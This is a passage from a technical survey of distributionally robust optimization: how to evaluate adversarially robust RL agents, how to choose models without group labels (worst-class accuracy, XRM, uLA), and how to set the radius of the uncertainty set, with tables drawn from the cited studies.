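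They compared six training methods, only two of which, SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA, train an adversarial policy alongside the agent. Their own method, Advis, starts by calculating how far any permitted perturbation could move the agent's outputs. This gives approximate worst-case probabilities $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ for the actions the agent has already taken. Advis then reweights the $N$ recorded runs by likelihood ratios to estimate the return under attack:

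$$\hat J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\prod_t\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}\right)R_i$$

Here $s_t^i$ and $a_t^i$ are the state and action at step $t$ of run $i$, $R_i$ is the run's return, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. Over a long run, the product can shrink toward zero or grow very large, so Andam and colleagues use shorter windows and estimators with lower variance. The method avoids the work of training an adversary, but it provides none for a common pool, so every comparison needs new attackers.

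One of these, PA-AD, learns which action would harm the agent most in each state and then looks for a perturbation that provokes it. Andam and colleagues varied five of its settings, which gave 432 configurations, and ran all of them against each of the six defences. For each defence they took the 5% of configurations that produced the lowest returns, about 22. They compared these sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members in the two sets together:

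$$J(S,T)=\frac{|S\cap T|}{|S\cup T|}$$

Two random sets of 22 would share about one configuration and have a similarity of about 0.03. If they shared half their members, their similarity would be 0.33. Andam and colleagues report low similarity between the defences and conclude that an attacker must be tuned separately for each one.

The conclusion is plausible, but the overlap is indirect evidence for it. If 100 configurations were almost equally strong, chance alone could decide which 22 ranked highest, and any of the 100 would work for every defence. A more direct measure would be how much damage a configuration chosen for one defence does to another, compared with the best configuration found for that second defence. The overlap test also concerns only the transfer of settings, because the attackers are trained from scratch against each defence. A pool like the one in Minmax reuses trained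 adversaries, which is a different kind of transfer.

Results with different attackers show how a limited test can change the ranking. Besides PA-AD, Andam and colleagues used SA-RL, which learns perturbations directly, and Robust SARSA, which learns to predict the agent's future reward and uses that prediction to choose perturbations. The table gives returns for a simulated walking robot. Each figure under an attacker is the lowest return across all of that attacker's configurations.

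| Defence | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,627 | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 2,155 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Radial | 3,114 | 543 | 792 | 824 | 543 |
| SA-Reg | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 | 401 |
| SA-ATLA | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 | 222 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 | 185 |

A test with only PA-AD would have ranked PA-ATLA first, and PA-ATLA trains against the same kind of adversary. Under Robust SARSA, PA-ATLA's return was less than half its return under PA-AD, and Advis ranked first. That lead is uncertain because both methods' returns had standard deviations above 1,000 under every attack and each method had only three training seeds. The order of SA-Reg and Radial under Robust SARSA also changed with perturbation size. SA-Reg had the higher return at the smallest limit (803 compared with 543) but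 the lower one when the limit was doubled (107 compared with 476).

Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three main tasks, but the comparison makes all the methods look slightly better than they are, because Andam and colleagues used the full set of attackers both to choose each method's final hyperparameters and to report its results. The number of configurations they chose from also differed between methods, with at most 72 for SA-Reg and at least 90 for Advis.

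### The mean, the minimum and CVaR over attackers

Andam and colleagues argue against using the mean to summarize results from a test with hundreds of attackers. In one comparison of five agents across the 432 PA-AD configurations, an agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers had a higher mean and median than one that never did. The minimum return avoids this problem but depends on a single attacker, so it can be too cautious when rare failures are tolerable.

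They recommend computing CVaR across attackers, which is the average return against the strongest fraction $\alpha$ of them. The CVaR used in training averages over examples instead. With $\alpha=0.05$, the attacker CVaR covers about 22 of 432 attackers, so one unusual result has less influence. The choice of $\alpha$ can decide the ranking. On the walking task, Advis did better than SA-Reg for $\alpha$ up to about 0.02, and SA-Reg did better above that.

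Ineffective attackers can distort CVaR but not the minimum. Suppose five of 100 attackers reduce agent X's return to 0 and the other 95 leave it at 1,000, while agent Y gets 400 against all of them. At $\alpha=0.05$, X scores 0 and Y scores 400. If we add 100 badly tuned attackers that leave X at 1,000 and Y at 400, the strongest 5% for X consists of ten attackers, five of them harmless, so X scores 500 and overtakes Y even though neither agent has changed. CVaR is therefore useful for describing results on a fixed, published set of attackers, but the minimum is the closer estimate of the worst case.

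Both summaries can also miss failures within an attack. Andam and colleagues ran each attack for 1,000 episodes and reported the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. An attacker that ruined one episode in five would hardly change that mean.

### A protocol for comparing models

Applied to DRO, these findings suggest the following procedure.

1. Fix the uncertainty set, the loss and the scoring data for all models.
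2. Put every saved adversary into a common pool.
3. Freeze each model, including those from ERM, and train new adversaries against it. Try the same configurations with the same computing budget for every model, and add the results to the pool.
4. Tune the adversaries on data separate from the scoring data, and keep some kinds of adversary out of all model selection.
5. Test every model against the whole pool and report the full table as well as the highest loss.
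6. Repeat the search with larger budgets and report whether the ranking changes.

A larger network for a reweighting adversary can express more reweightings, so it enlarges the uncertainty set, whereas a better search for image perturbations leaves the permitted set unchanged. If the network takes the labels as input and is large enough to reproduce the classifier, it can single out that classifier's errors even on new data. With 0-1 loss and a limit on the KL divergence alone, the models would then be ranked by average error again. The developer should therefore give every model adversaries of the same architecture and improve the search within it, for instance with more restarts, longer training or other learning rates.

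Equal budgets do not make the estimates equally accurate. Suppose 5% of configurations expose a serious weakness in one model and only 1% expose an equally serious one in another. The table gives the chance that a random search finds at least one such configuration for each model.

| Configurations tried | 5% are effective | 1% are effective |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 7% |
| 28 | 76% | 25% |
| 56 | 94% | 43% |

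With 28 configurations, the second model would probably appear more robust. Andam and colleagues attacked PA-ATLA with Robust SARSA, using random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 configurations. Larger searches came closer to the full grid's results, but none found a stronger attack than the grid did. Anyone who tries only a few configurations can therefore expect to overestimate robustness, by an amount that may differ between models.

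A full search, which trained 2,328 attackers against each of the six defences, took about 8,300 CPU-hours per task in total, or about 36 minutes per attacker. A developer with less compute can start with a small, equal search for every model and then use the remaining compute on the apparent winner. The extra search can only lower the winner's score, so it makes a false victory less likely. If that model loses its lead, however, it should be compared with the others again using equal compute.

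More searching cannot prove that no stronger adversary exists, but in rare cases a mathematical guarantee can settle how models rank. Among the models for handwritten digits that Croce and Hein tested, the leader had an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced every other model to 92.83% or less, so no stronger attack of the same kind could move the leader out of first place on those test images.

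## Choosing models without group labels: class accuracy and inferred groups

Training a fresh set of adversaries against every candidate model takes a lot of computing, and the search can still miss the group that matters. A developer without group labels does have class labels, since supervised training requires them. Worst-class accuracy treats each class as a group. If $\hat a_y(c)$ is the validation accuracy of checkpoint $c$ on examples of class $y$, the rule keeps

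$$\hat c=\arg\max_c\,\min_y\,\hat a_y(c)$$

On Waterbirds, it compares accuracy on waterbirds with accuracy on landbirds and ignores the background.

### When a class reveals a failing group

In Waterbirds and CelebA, every group lies inside one class, so a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies. Worst-class accuracy therefore cannot be lower than worst-group accuracy and can be much higher. Worst-class accuracy helps with selection only if the failing group makes up a large enough share of its class. Blond men are 0.85% of all CelebA training images but 5.7% of the images of blond people, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy on the blond class by 5.7 points.

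The result depends on how the minority group is divided between classes, as the invented models A and B illustrate. A is wrong on 70% of the 500 minority examples and B on 20%. Suppose there are two classes, and each model's error rate on majority examples is the same in both.

| Location of the minority | Worst-class accuracy of A | Worst-class accuracy of B | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in a class of 2,000 | 78.9% | 87.9% | B |
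| All in a class of 5,000 | 88.7% | 89.5% | B |
| Half in each of two classes of 5,000 | 92.0% | 90.0% | A |

When the minority is all in one class, the rule picks B if the minority makes up more than about 8.7% of that class. When the minority is split evenly between the classes, A is wrong on 8% of each class and B on 10%, so the rule picks A, as average error would. A tumour detector could have this problem if images from one old scanner obscured both healthy and diseased tissue. If the scanner only made healthy tissue look diseased, the errors would all be in the healthy class and easier to detect.

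Accuracy estimates are also less noisy for classes than for groups. CelebA's validation set should contain about 3,000 blond people, compared with 170 blond men. At a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 0.8 points for the class and 3.5 points for the group.

### Results on real datasets

The main test is the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 models using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data. For six of these datasets, the table extends the earlier comparison between overall accuracy and the oracle to other stopping rules. It shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the oracle, averaged over many training methods.

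| Stopping rule | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MetaShift | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Worst-class F1 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| AUROC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies. F1 combines recall, the share of a class that the model finds, with precision, the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

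Selecting models by worst-class accuracy recovers most of the performance lost when selecting by overall accuracy. It is less clear that worst-class accuracy is better than balanced accuracy, since balanced accuracy did slightly better on CelebA and the losses there had standard deviations of five to six points. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold at which a score becomes a positive prediction, so a model that puts nearly everything in the larger class can still have a high AUROC. This may be why AUROC did much worse than the class-based accuracies.

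Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose hyperparameters. Removing the group labels from validation in this way lowered worst-group accuracy by less than two points on average across all methods.

The six datasets in the table suit worst-class selection because each has only two classes and defines its groups within them. A small loss relative to the oracle doesn't mean the selected model is robust, since there may have been no robust model to select. With worst-class selection and no group labels at any stage, ERM reached only 57.6% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and CVaR training reached 60.2%. Over all 12 datasets, CVaR training averaged 57.8%, two points below ERM, while Group DRO with classes as its groups averaged 64.5%. In the earlier CelebA study, group-blind rules lost up to 32 points on models trained with CVaR-DORO, but the study did not test worst-class accuracy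 as a selection rule.

*Rank2Replace* (2026) uses class-based selection, choosing every method's hyperparameters by the sum of balanced accuracy and macro F1 (the mean of the classes' F1 scores). Yang and colleagues' results support balanced accuracy more than F1 when the aim is worst-group accuracy.

### The cost in precision

F1 does worse partly because it rewards precision, which can conflict with worst-group accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model flags 60 ill patients and 20 healthy ones, while another flags 90 ill patients and 210 healthy ones.

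| | Flags 80 patients | Flags 300 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ill patients | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy on healthy patients | 98% | 77% |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 75% | 30% |
| Overall accuracy | 94% | 78% |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy favors the model that flags 300 patients, which scores 77% against the other model's 60%, although 70% of its alarms are false. Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision on representative datasets. A developer who needs few false alarms could therefore prefer a different model from one who needs to avoid missing cases in any group. With either measure, developers still have to decide how serious each kind of error is.

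### Average validation scores can succeed or fail on the same data

Average accuracy can be a good selection rule if the validation data contain enough examples from the minority group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reweights training data using a reference set drawn from the validation data. On Waterbirds, its method reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.9% with group labels. Without them, selecting models and hyperparameters by average validation accuracy, it reached 89.3%. But waterbirds on land make up about 11% of the validation set, compared with 1.2% of the training set, so average validation accuracy gives them almost ten times the weight that average training accuracy would.

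This is no guarantee, as Mansouri (2026) found on the same dataset in *Fisher-Glass Learning*. The method adds a training penalty for subpopulations in which the data barely distinguish the real signal from a nuisance such as the background. To choose among five penalty strengths, including zero, its group-free procedure kept the models whose validation log loss was within one standard error of the lowest, then picked the one with the best information score. In all five training runs, this gave the same model as minimizing validation log loss alone.

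The selected models had 2.1 points higher average accuracy than matched continued training without the penalty, but their worst-group accuracy was 12.6 points lower (95% interval 3.7 to 21.6), at 43.1% instead of 55.7%. Using group labels to choose the model with the best worst-group validation accuracy among those that had passed the loss filter raised this only to 44.2%, so the filter had probably already removed the better models.

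Mansouri designed this analysis after seeing earlier test results, and it covers only a linear last layer on one dataset. It still shows that selecting a model by average loss can hurt worst-group accuracy even when the validation set is fairly balanced. The selection rule matters little if all the candidate models do about equally well on the worst group, but if some gain average accuracy by doing worse on that group, an average can favour them.

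### Inferring groups from another model's errors

In many failing groups, an easy cue, or shortcut, points to the wrong class, as the background does for waterbirds on land. A model that relies on the shortcut will make most of its errors in these groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains one model briefly, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. But choosing its hyperparameters by average validation accuracy sharply lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the method still needed group labels for selection.

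The same idea can supply validation groups. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, derive how many of a reference model's errors come from the minority. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples for which the shortcut gives the right class, and let $\epsilon$ be how often the reference model departs from the shortcut. With two classes, the minority's share of the errors is

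$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For a minority of 5%, the share is 72% when $\epsilon=0.02$, but it falls to 32% when $\epsilon=0.1$ and 17% when $\epsilon=0.2$. A useful reference model must therefore follow the shortcut closely, so it performs poorly on the actual task.

The inferred group can be useful even if it includes majority examples. In the case of A and B, suppose the inferred group is the 400 minority and 475 majority examples that a reference model gets wrong. If A's and B's errors within each group are unrelated to the reference model's, A is right on about 65% of the inferred group and B on about 86%. The rule picks B, although more than half of the inferred group comes from the majority.

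The result is unfair if one candidate resembles the reference model. If A were the reference model, its accuracy on the inferred group would be zero by construction, so no other candidate could score lower. Testing several models against an adversary trained on only one of them has the same problem.

### XRM: two models that exaggerate a shortcut

The reference model has its own hyperparameters. If it trains for too long, it may memorize the minority examples and stop getting them wrong. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this on Waterbirds, where groups inferred by earlier methods led to a worst-group accuracy of 79% when the reference model stopped training at exactly the right time, and 68% otherwise. Finding the right time required group labels.

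Their method, cross-risk minimization (XRM), works as follows.

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train a "twin" classifier on each.
2. During training, check each example with the twin that does not train on it. If that twin predicts a different class from the label, replace the label by the prediction with probability $(Kp-1)/(K-1)$, where $p$ is the twin's confidence and $K$ is the number of classes.
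3. Choose the twins' hyperparameters by the number of labels that differ from the originals at the end of training, keeping the setting with the most.
4. Put every training and validation example that either twin gets wrong into one environment, and the rest into another. Each combination of class and environment is a group.
5. Train a robust model on these groups and select it by its lowest accuracy on the inferred validation groups.

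With two classes and a confidence of 90%, the probability of replacing a label is 80%. Each replacement makes the twins rely more on the shortcut, so more and more waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird". Counting the replaced labels allows tuning without group labels. However, a mislabelled image can also cause a confident mistake and end up in the minority group.

Pezeshki and colleagues used class labels, human group labels and XRM groups in turn. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, measured on the human-labeled groups and averaged over ten runs. MultiNLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

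| Dataset | ERM, classes | ERM, human groups | ERM, XRM groups | Group DRO, classes | Group DRO, human groups | Group DRO, XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4 | 66.4 | 66.4 | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 54.3 | 55.1 | 58.6 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments | 67.2 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Average | 64.0 | 66.9 | 64.7 | 67.7 | 80.5 | 80.4 |

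With Group DRO, which used the groups for both training and selection, XRM groups did as well as human labels and almost 13 points better than classes. ERM ignores groups during training, so its three columns differ only in the groups used for selection. In that comparison, XRM groups beat classes by an average of only 0.7 points. On CivilComments, selecting with XRM groups was 2.5 points worse than selecting with classes and 9.3 points worse than selecting with human groups. The table therefore gives little evidence that XRM groups are much better than classes for selection alone, although ERM may have produced few robust models to choose from.

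The benefit also depends on the training method. When training discarded examples until all groups were equally large, XRM groups gave 44.6% on CivilComments, compared with 71.1% for human groups and 65.4% for classes.

### uLA: a reference model that cannot memorize

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, limit the reference model in another way. For most of their tasks, they train a network on unlabelled images, for instance to match two altered versions of the same picture. They then freeze the network and fit a single linear layer on top to predict the class. This layer is too simple to memorize many exceptions, so its predictions tend to follow the shortcut.

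Their method, unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), uses these predictions to correct for the shortcut when training the final model, and also to select it. Let $S_{y,b}$ be the validation examples with true class $y$ for which the reference model predicts $b$. The selection score is the lowest accuracy over these sets:

$$\min_{y,b}\;\frac{\text{number of correct predictions in }S_{y,b}}{|S_{y,b}|}$$

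With two classes there are four sets. If the reference model used only the background in Waterbirds, these sets would be exactly the four true groups. For tasks with many classes, Tsirigotis and colleagues use the mean over the sets instead of the minimum.

Without any group labels, uLA reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, compared with 72.6% and 47.2% for ERM. The best competing method that used group labels only for validation reached 90.5% and 88.1%. These figures again reflect the combined effects of training and model selection.

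Tsirigotis and colleagues tested the score itself in a separate experiment, running many hyperparameter settings on a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial image corruptions, in which only 1% of training images went against the shortcut. The correlation between a run's best validation score and its group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.89. The correlation was 0.69 when the reference model was trained on class labels from start to finish. Such a model can fit the whole training set, and the score then reduces to ordinary accuracy. The score is informative, but a correlation of 0.82 leaves about a third of the variation in test accuracy unexplained.

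### A test of inferred groups during training

Garg and colleagues (2026) build the grouping into the classifier. Their network is a tree. Examples that its first stage classifies correctly go to an "easy" branch, and the rest go to a "hard" one. They compute validation accuracy separately for the examples assigned to each branch and use the lowest as the selection score. They use this score to tune hyperparameters, decide when to stop training and choose the tree's depth.

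The rank correlation between this score and true worst-group accuracy during training was 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on a set of coloured digits and 0.71 on images of skin lesions. It was only 0.43 on a task with digits from 0 to 9 in which 8 was rare. The first stage already classified many 8s correctly, so the hard branch no longer matched the minority. The final model had a worst-group accuracy of 93.7%, slightly below the 93.9% that Garg and colleagues report for ERM.

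High correlations during training are encouraging, but they may arise because both measures rise in early epochs, even if the score cannot rank the best few checkpoints. The score is also a poor estimate of worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, at the tree's second level, it averaged 70% on validation data, while true worst-group accuracy on the test set was 86%.

### When the easy feature is the right one

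XRM, uLA and the tree all assume that a simple model learns the shortcut first and that the shortcut is what will fail after a distribution shift. Pezeshki and colleagues constructed two digit-classification problems to show what happens when the second assumption is false. Both have the same pooled training data, in which the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time and its colour 85%. In one problem, the shape stays reliable in the test set and the colour becomes misleading. In the other, the colour stays reliable and the shape becomes misleading.

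| Feature that stays reliable | ERM | Group DRO with XRM groups | Best possible with that feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (harder to learn) | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour (easier to learn) | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM gains 34 points in one case and loses 28 in the other. The pooled data are the same in both cases, so no selection rule can use them alone to distinguish the two. The developer needs outside knowledge, for example that a bird's species does not depend on the background.

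Inferred groups also can't reveal a combination missing from the validation data. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of coloured objects, leaving half of the shape and colour combinations out of both training and validation. uLA had a balanced test accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 47.7% for ERM. However, they attribute the gain to pretraining on unlabelled images, and extracting the shortcut remained difficult.

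Even when the validation data include the minority group, they may contain too few examples of it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) kept the shortcut as strong in the validation data as in the training data. To infer groups, they clustered heatmaps showing which parts of an image had influenced a model's prediction. The clustering worked poorly for complex features and very small groups, and the lack of minority examples made model selection unreliable. Results on Waterbirds and the coloured digits, which have much more balanced validation sets, may therefore be too optimistic for a developer whose validation data come from the same source as the training data.

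A small number of true group labels can be more useful than a more elaborate way of guessing them. A method by Shen and colleagues that predicts group membership from a small labelled part of the validation data outperformed XRM and four other baselines. The baselines also used the labelled images for tuning, so the comparison does not measure how well XRM works without labels. But it suggests that developers who can label a few hundred or a few thousand examples should use them to infer groups as well as to choose between finished models.

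## Setting the size of the uncertainty set

DRO needs a radius for its uncertainty set before training can start. Unlike the learning rate, the radius changes the objective that the model is trained on. A larger uncertainty set contains every smaller one, so a model's worst-case loss never falls as the radius grows. A developer who trained at several radii and kept the run with the lowest robust training loss would therefore always choose radius zero, which is ERM.

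Scoring two models at different radii can reverse their ranking. Models A and B from the invented case have error rates of 8% and 10%. In a chi-squared ball with a factor of one half in front of the divergence, A's worst-case error is 20% at a radius of 0.1 and 46% at a radius of 1, while B's is 23% and 52%. If the developer scored B at the smaller radius and A at the larger one, B would appear twice as robust, although A has the lower worst-case error at both radii.

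Scoring all models at the same radius makes the comparison valid but doesn't determine which radius to use. The model trained at that radius has an advantage because its training minimized the same quantity. The choice of radius therefore has to be based on other information, such as the size of a group that needs protection, the amount of training data or the results on validation data.

### From the smallest group to protect

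In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues derive a radius from the share $\alpha$ of the smallest group. Their Proposition 1 covers a family of f-divergences and states that with a radius of $\rho=f(1/\alpha)$, the worst-case loss over the ball is at least as high as the loss of every group. A developer needs to know only $\alpha$, not who belongs to which group. For the chi-squared divergence, the rule gives

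$$\rho=\tfrac12\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)^2$$

This is 8 for a smallest group of 20% and 180.5 for one of 5%.

These radii are much larger than necessary. A chi-squared ball of radius $\frac12(1/\alpha-1)$ already contains the test distribution consisting only of the smallest group, where $\alpha$ is that group's share. For a group of 5%, this radius is 9.5. The table compares the two radii, and its last column gives the smallest group that could make up an entire test distribution in the ball from Proposition 1.

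| Smallest group | Radius that contains it | Radius from Proposition 1 | Smallest group covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 8 | 5.9% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 180.5 | 0.28% |
| 0.85% (blond men in CelebA) | 58 | 6,770 | 0.007% |

A developer who follows the proposition to protect groups of 5% is therefore protecting any 28 examples in 10,000. Training in batches makes this worse. In a batch of $n$ equally weighted examples, the largest possible chi-squared distance is $(n-1)/2$, which an adversary reaches by putting all the weight on one example. A radius of 180.5 allows this in any batch of up to 362 examples, so training on such a batch minimizes its highest single loss.

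The smaller radius removes only part of the pessimism. Zhai and colleagues show that the chi-squared worst case is at least as high as CVaR at the same $\alpha$, and this also holds for the smaller ball. CVaR limits each ratio, but the chi-squared ball limits only the average squared ratio, so its adversary can put more weight on a few examples, including mislabelled ones. For model A and groups of at least 20%, the worst-case error is 40% under CVaR, 62% in the smaller chi-squared ball and 100% in the larger one. No group of that size can have an error rate above 40%, so both chi-squared figures overstate the risk.

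The rule also assumes that the test data might come entirely from the smallest group. If a developer expects a group to grow from 5% to at most half of all cases, a chi-squared radius of about 2.1 is enough. For KL, the radius for a test set drawn entirely from one group is $\log(1/\alpha)$, as in the Minmax filter.

### From sampling error

A second approach sets the radius by how far the training sample may be from the distribution it came from. One option is to make the radius large enough that a Wasserstein ball around the sample contains that distribution with high probability. The ball must be large when the data have many dimensions, because the required radius shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ examples in $d>2$ dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the radius requires 1,024 times as much data.

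Robust Wasserstein profile inference, developed by Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy, asks for less. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain the rule. Every distribution in the ball has its own best parameters, the ones that minimize expected loss under it. Let $\Lambda_\delta$ be the set of all these parameters for a ball of radius $\delta$, and let $\theta^*$ be the best parameters for the true distribution. The rule picks the smallest radius for which $\Lambda_\delta$ contains $\theta^*$ with a chosen probability, such as 95%:

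$$\delta^*=\min\{\delta:\;\Pr(\theta^*\in\Lambda_\delta)\ge 0.95\}$$

The ball may leave out the true distribution, as long as it contains some distribution with the same best parameters.

Estimating a mean shows how this works. With squared loss, the best parameter for any distribution is its mean. If we measure movements by their squared length, averaged over the examples, the smallest change that gives the sample a different mean moves every example by the same amount. Its size is the squared difference between the means, so the radius is the square of 1.96 standard errors. For data with a standard deviation of 1, the distributions in the ball have means within 0.196 of the sample mean with 100 examples, and within 0.0196 with 10,000. This range is the ordinary 95% confidence interval. The radius shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ because it is a squared distance, while the distance the mean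 can move shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

The radius also has a familiar role in regularization. For logistic regression with a suitable transport cost, Blanchet and colleagues give the identity

$$\min_\theta\max_{q\in\mathcal Q_\delta}R_q(\theta)=\min_\theta\big\{R_{\hat p}(\theta)+\delta\,\|\theta\|\big\}$$

Moving an input by some distance can raise the logistic loss by at most that distance times the size of the coefficients. An adversary that can move the inputs by an average of $\delta$ therefore adds at most $\delta\|\theta\|$ to the loss. With $\delta=0.1$ and coefficients of size 3, it adds at most 0.3. Since $\delta$ multiplies the size of the coefficients, it acts as a regularization strength, and profile inference can set it without trying out several values. In the original experiments, profile inference performed about as well as cross-validation, which repeatedly trains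 on part of the data and tests on the rest. Blanchet and colleagues themselves used cross-validation in the 2017 paper, where they also learned the transport cost from the data.

The identity assumes an infinite distance between examples with different labels, so every distribution in the ball has the same proportion of each label as the training data. If a disease becomes twice as common after deployment, the ball won't contain the new distribution at any radius.

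Sampling error is a different problem from distribution shift. Suppose the mean in the example above moves by half a standard deviation between training and use. That is about 2.6 times as far as the ball reaches with 100 examples and 26 times as far with 10,000. More training data shrinks the ball but not the shift. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) observes that most guarantees for DRO require a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows, which makes DRO a remedy for overfitting but not for a sizable shift.

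Their own analysis keeps the shift in the formula. They bound the excess loss on the test distribution, meaning the loss beyond that of the best possible decision there. Two terms of the bound depend on the radius $r$:

$$L\cdot(\text{distance from the test distribution to the ball})\;+\;\Lambda_r$$

Here $L$ is the greatest rate at which the loss can change as an example moves, and $\Lambda_r$ is how much an adversary with radius $r$ can raise the loss of the decision that is best for the training distribution. Increasing the radius lowers the first term until the ball reaches the test distribution, but it also raises the second term.

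The bound doesn't guarantee that any radius helps. In an example from Li and colleagues, the test distribution is at a distance $D$, and for any radius $r$ up to $D$, the two terms are $D-r$ and $r$. They add up to $D$, the same as the bound for ERM, and a radius beyond $D$ makes the bound worse. DRO and ERM also give the same decision for every radius below 1. The bound can improve only if the best decision for the training distribution is less sensitive to movement than $L$ allows.

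### From validation data

A third option is to try several radii and compare the resulting models on data outside the training set. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, do this for an uncertainty set based on contamination. Their adversary keeps a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the training distribution and replaces the rest with anything inside a region that holds most of the data. The worst-case loss is

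$$(1-\varepsilon)\times\text{average loss}+\varepsilon\times\text{highest loss in the region}$$

Modelers can use the training sample to calibrate the region, with a guarantee that it contains, for example, 95% of the training distribution. They cannot get such a guarantee for $\varepsilon$, the fraction of contaminated cases, because contamination appears only after deployment. The same training data are compatible with a future in which 1% of cases are contaminated and one in which 20% are.

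Their first task with real data was to predict Californian house prices. They trained linear models on the eastern half of the data, skipped the next 30% and tested on the westernmost 20%. To choose $\varepsilon$ and the other methods' hyperparameters, they divided the eastern half into 34 geographic blocks, held out a third at a time, and kept the setting with the lowest average error on the held-out blocks. For comparison, they also used the western test data to select the settings with the lowest average over the worst 2% of errors. The table gives the mean absolute error in the west, in thousands of dollars.

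| Method | Chosen by cross-validation | Chosen on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination set | 106.9 | 93.1 |
| Wasserstein DRO | 123.2 | 98.1 |
| KL DRO | 126.6 | 111.1 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 126.8 | 131.3 |
| CVaR | 129.9 | 118.9 |
| Ridge regression | 132.0 | 99.9 |
| ERM | 126.6 | 126.6 |

Ridge regression (ordinary least squares with an L2 penalty) went from worst to third best. Cross-validation tried the better settings for ridge regression, Wasserstein DRO and KL DRO but did not select them. The blocks held out in the east evidently did not represent the shift to the west well. For chi-squared DRO, the setting chosen on the test data was slightly worse than the cross-validated one, even by the measure used to choose it, so the two searches must have covered different values.

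The contamination set came first in both columns, but its lead over Wasserstein DRO shrank from $16,300 to $5,000 when the test data guided the choice of size. Much of its advantage therefore came from losing less when the size was chosen poorly. This helps a developer who has no better validation data, but it is weaker evidence that the contamination set describes the shift better.

The second task was CivilComments, with a linear classifier on word counts. Chen and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ by what they call minimax validation, which meant trying 21 values and keeping the one with the highest worst-group validation accuracy. This is the standard worst-group rule, and unlike the Minmax criterion it needs group labels. A version of Group DRO with an added contamination term reached a worst-group test accuracy of 51.6% at $\varepsilon=0.45$, compared with 45.6% for plain Group DRO, 24.7%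 for chi-squared DRO and 23.0% for CVaR. The new method had more attempts than plain Group DRO, which has no $\varepsilon$ to tune, but the six-point gap is large compared with the standard deviation of about one point between runs.

A search over radii also needs a sensible range. A KL ball around $n$ equally weighted examples stops growing at a radius of $\log n$, where the adversary can put all its weight on the worst example. In an inventory experiment by Chen and colleagues, one method used samples of 50 simulated demands, so the limit was about 3.9. Radii of 5 and 10, both above the limit, gave identical results.

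### How much the radius mattered in a large benchmark

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 22 methods with 200 configurations each on tabular data, such as census records from different US states. DRO methods were sensitive to their configuration, and accuracy on the training population was often a poor guide to accuracy on the test population. For income prediction, training-population accuracy explained 84% of the variation in test accuracy between configurations when the shift was mainly in people's ages, but only 19% when models trained in California were tested in Puerto Rico. For traffic accidents in California and Oregon, it explained 4%.

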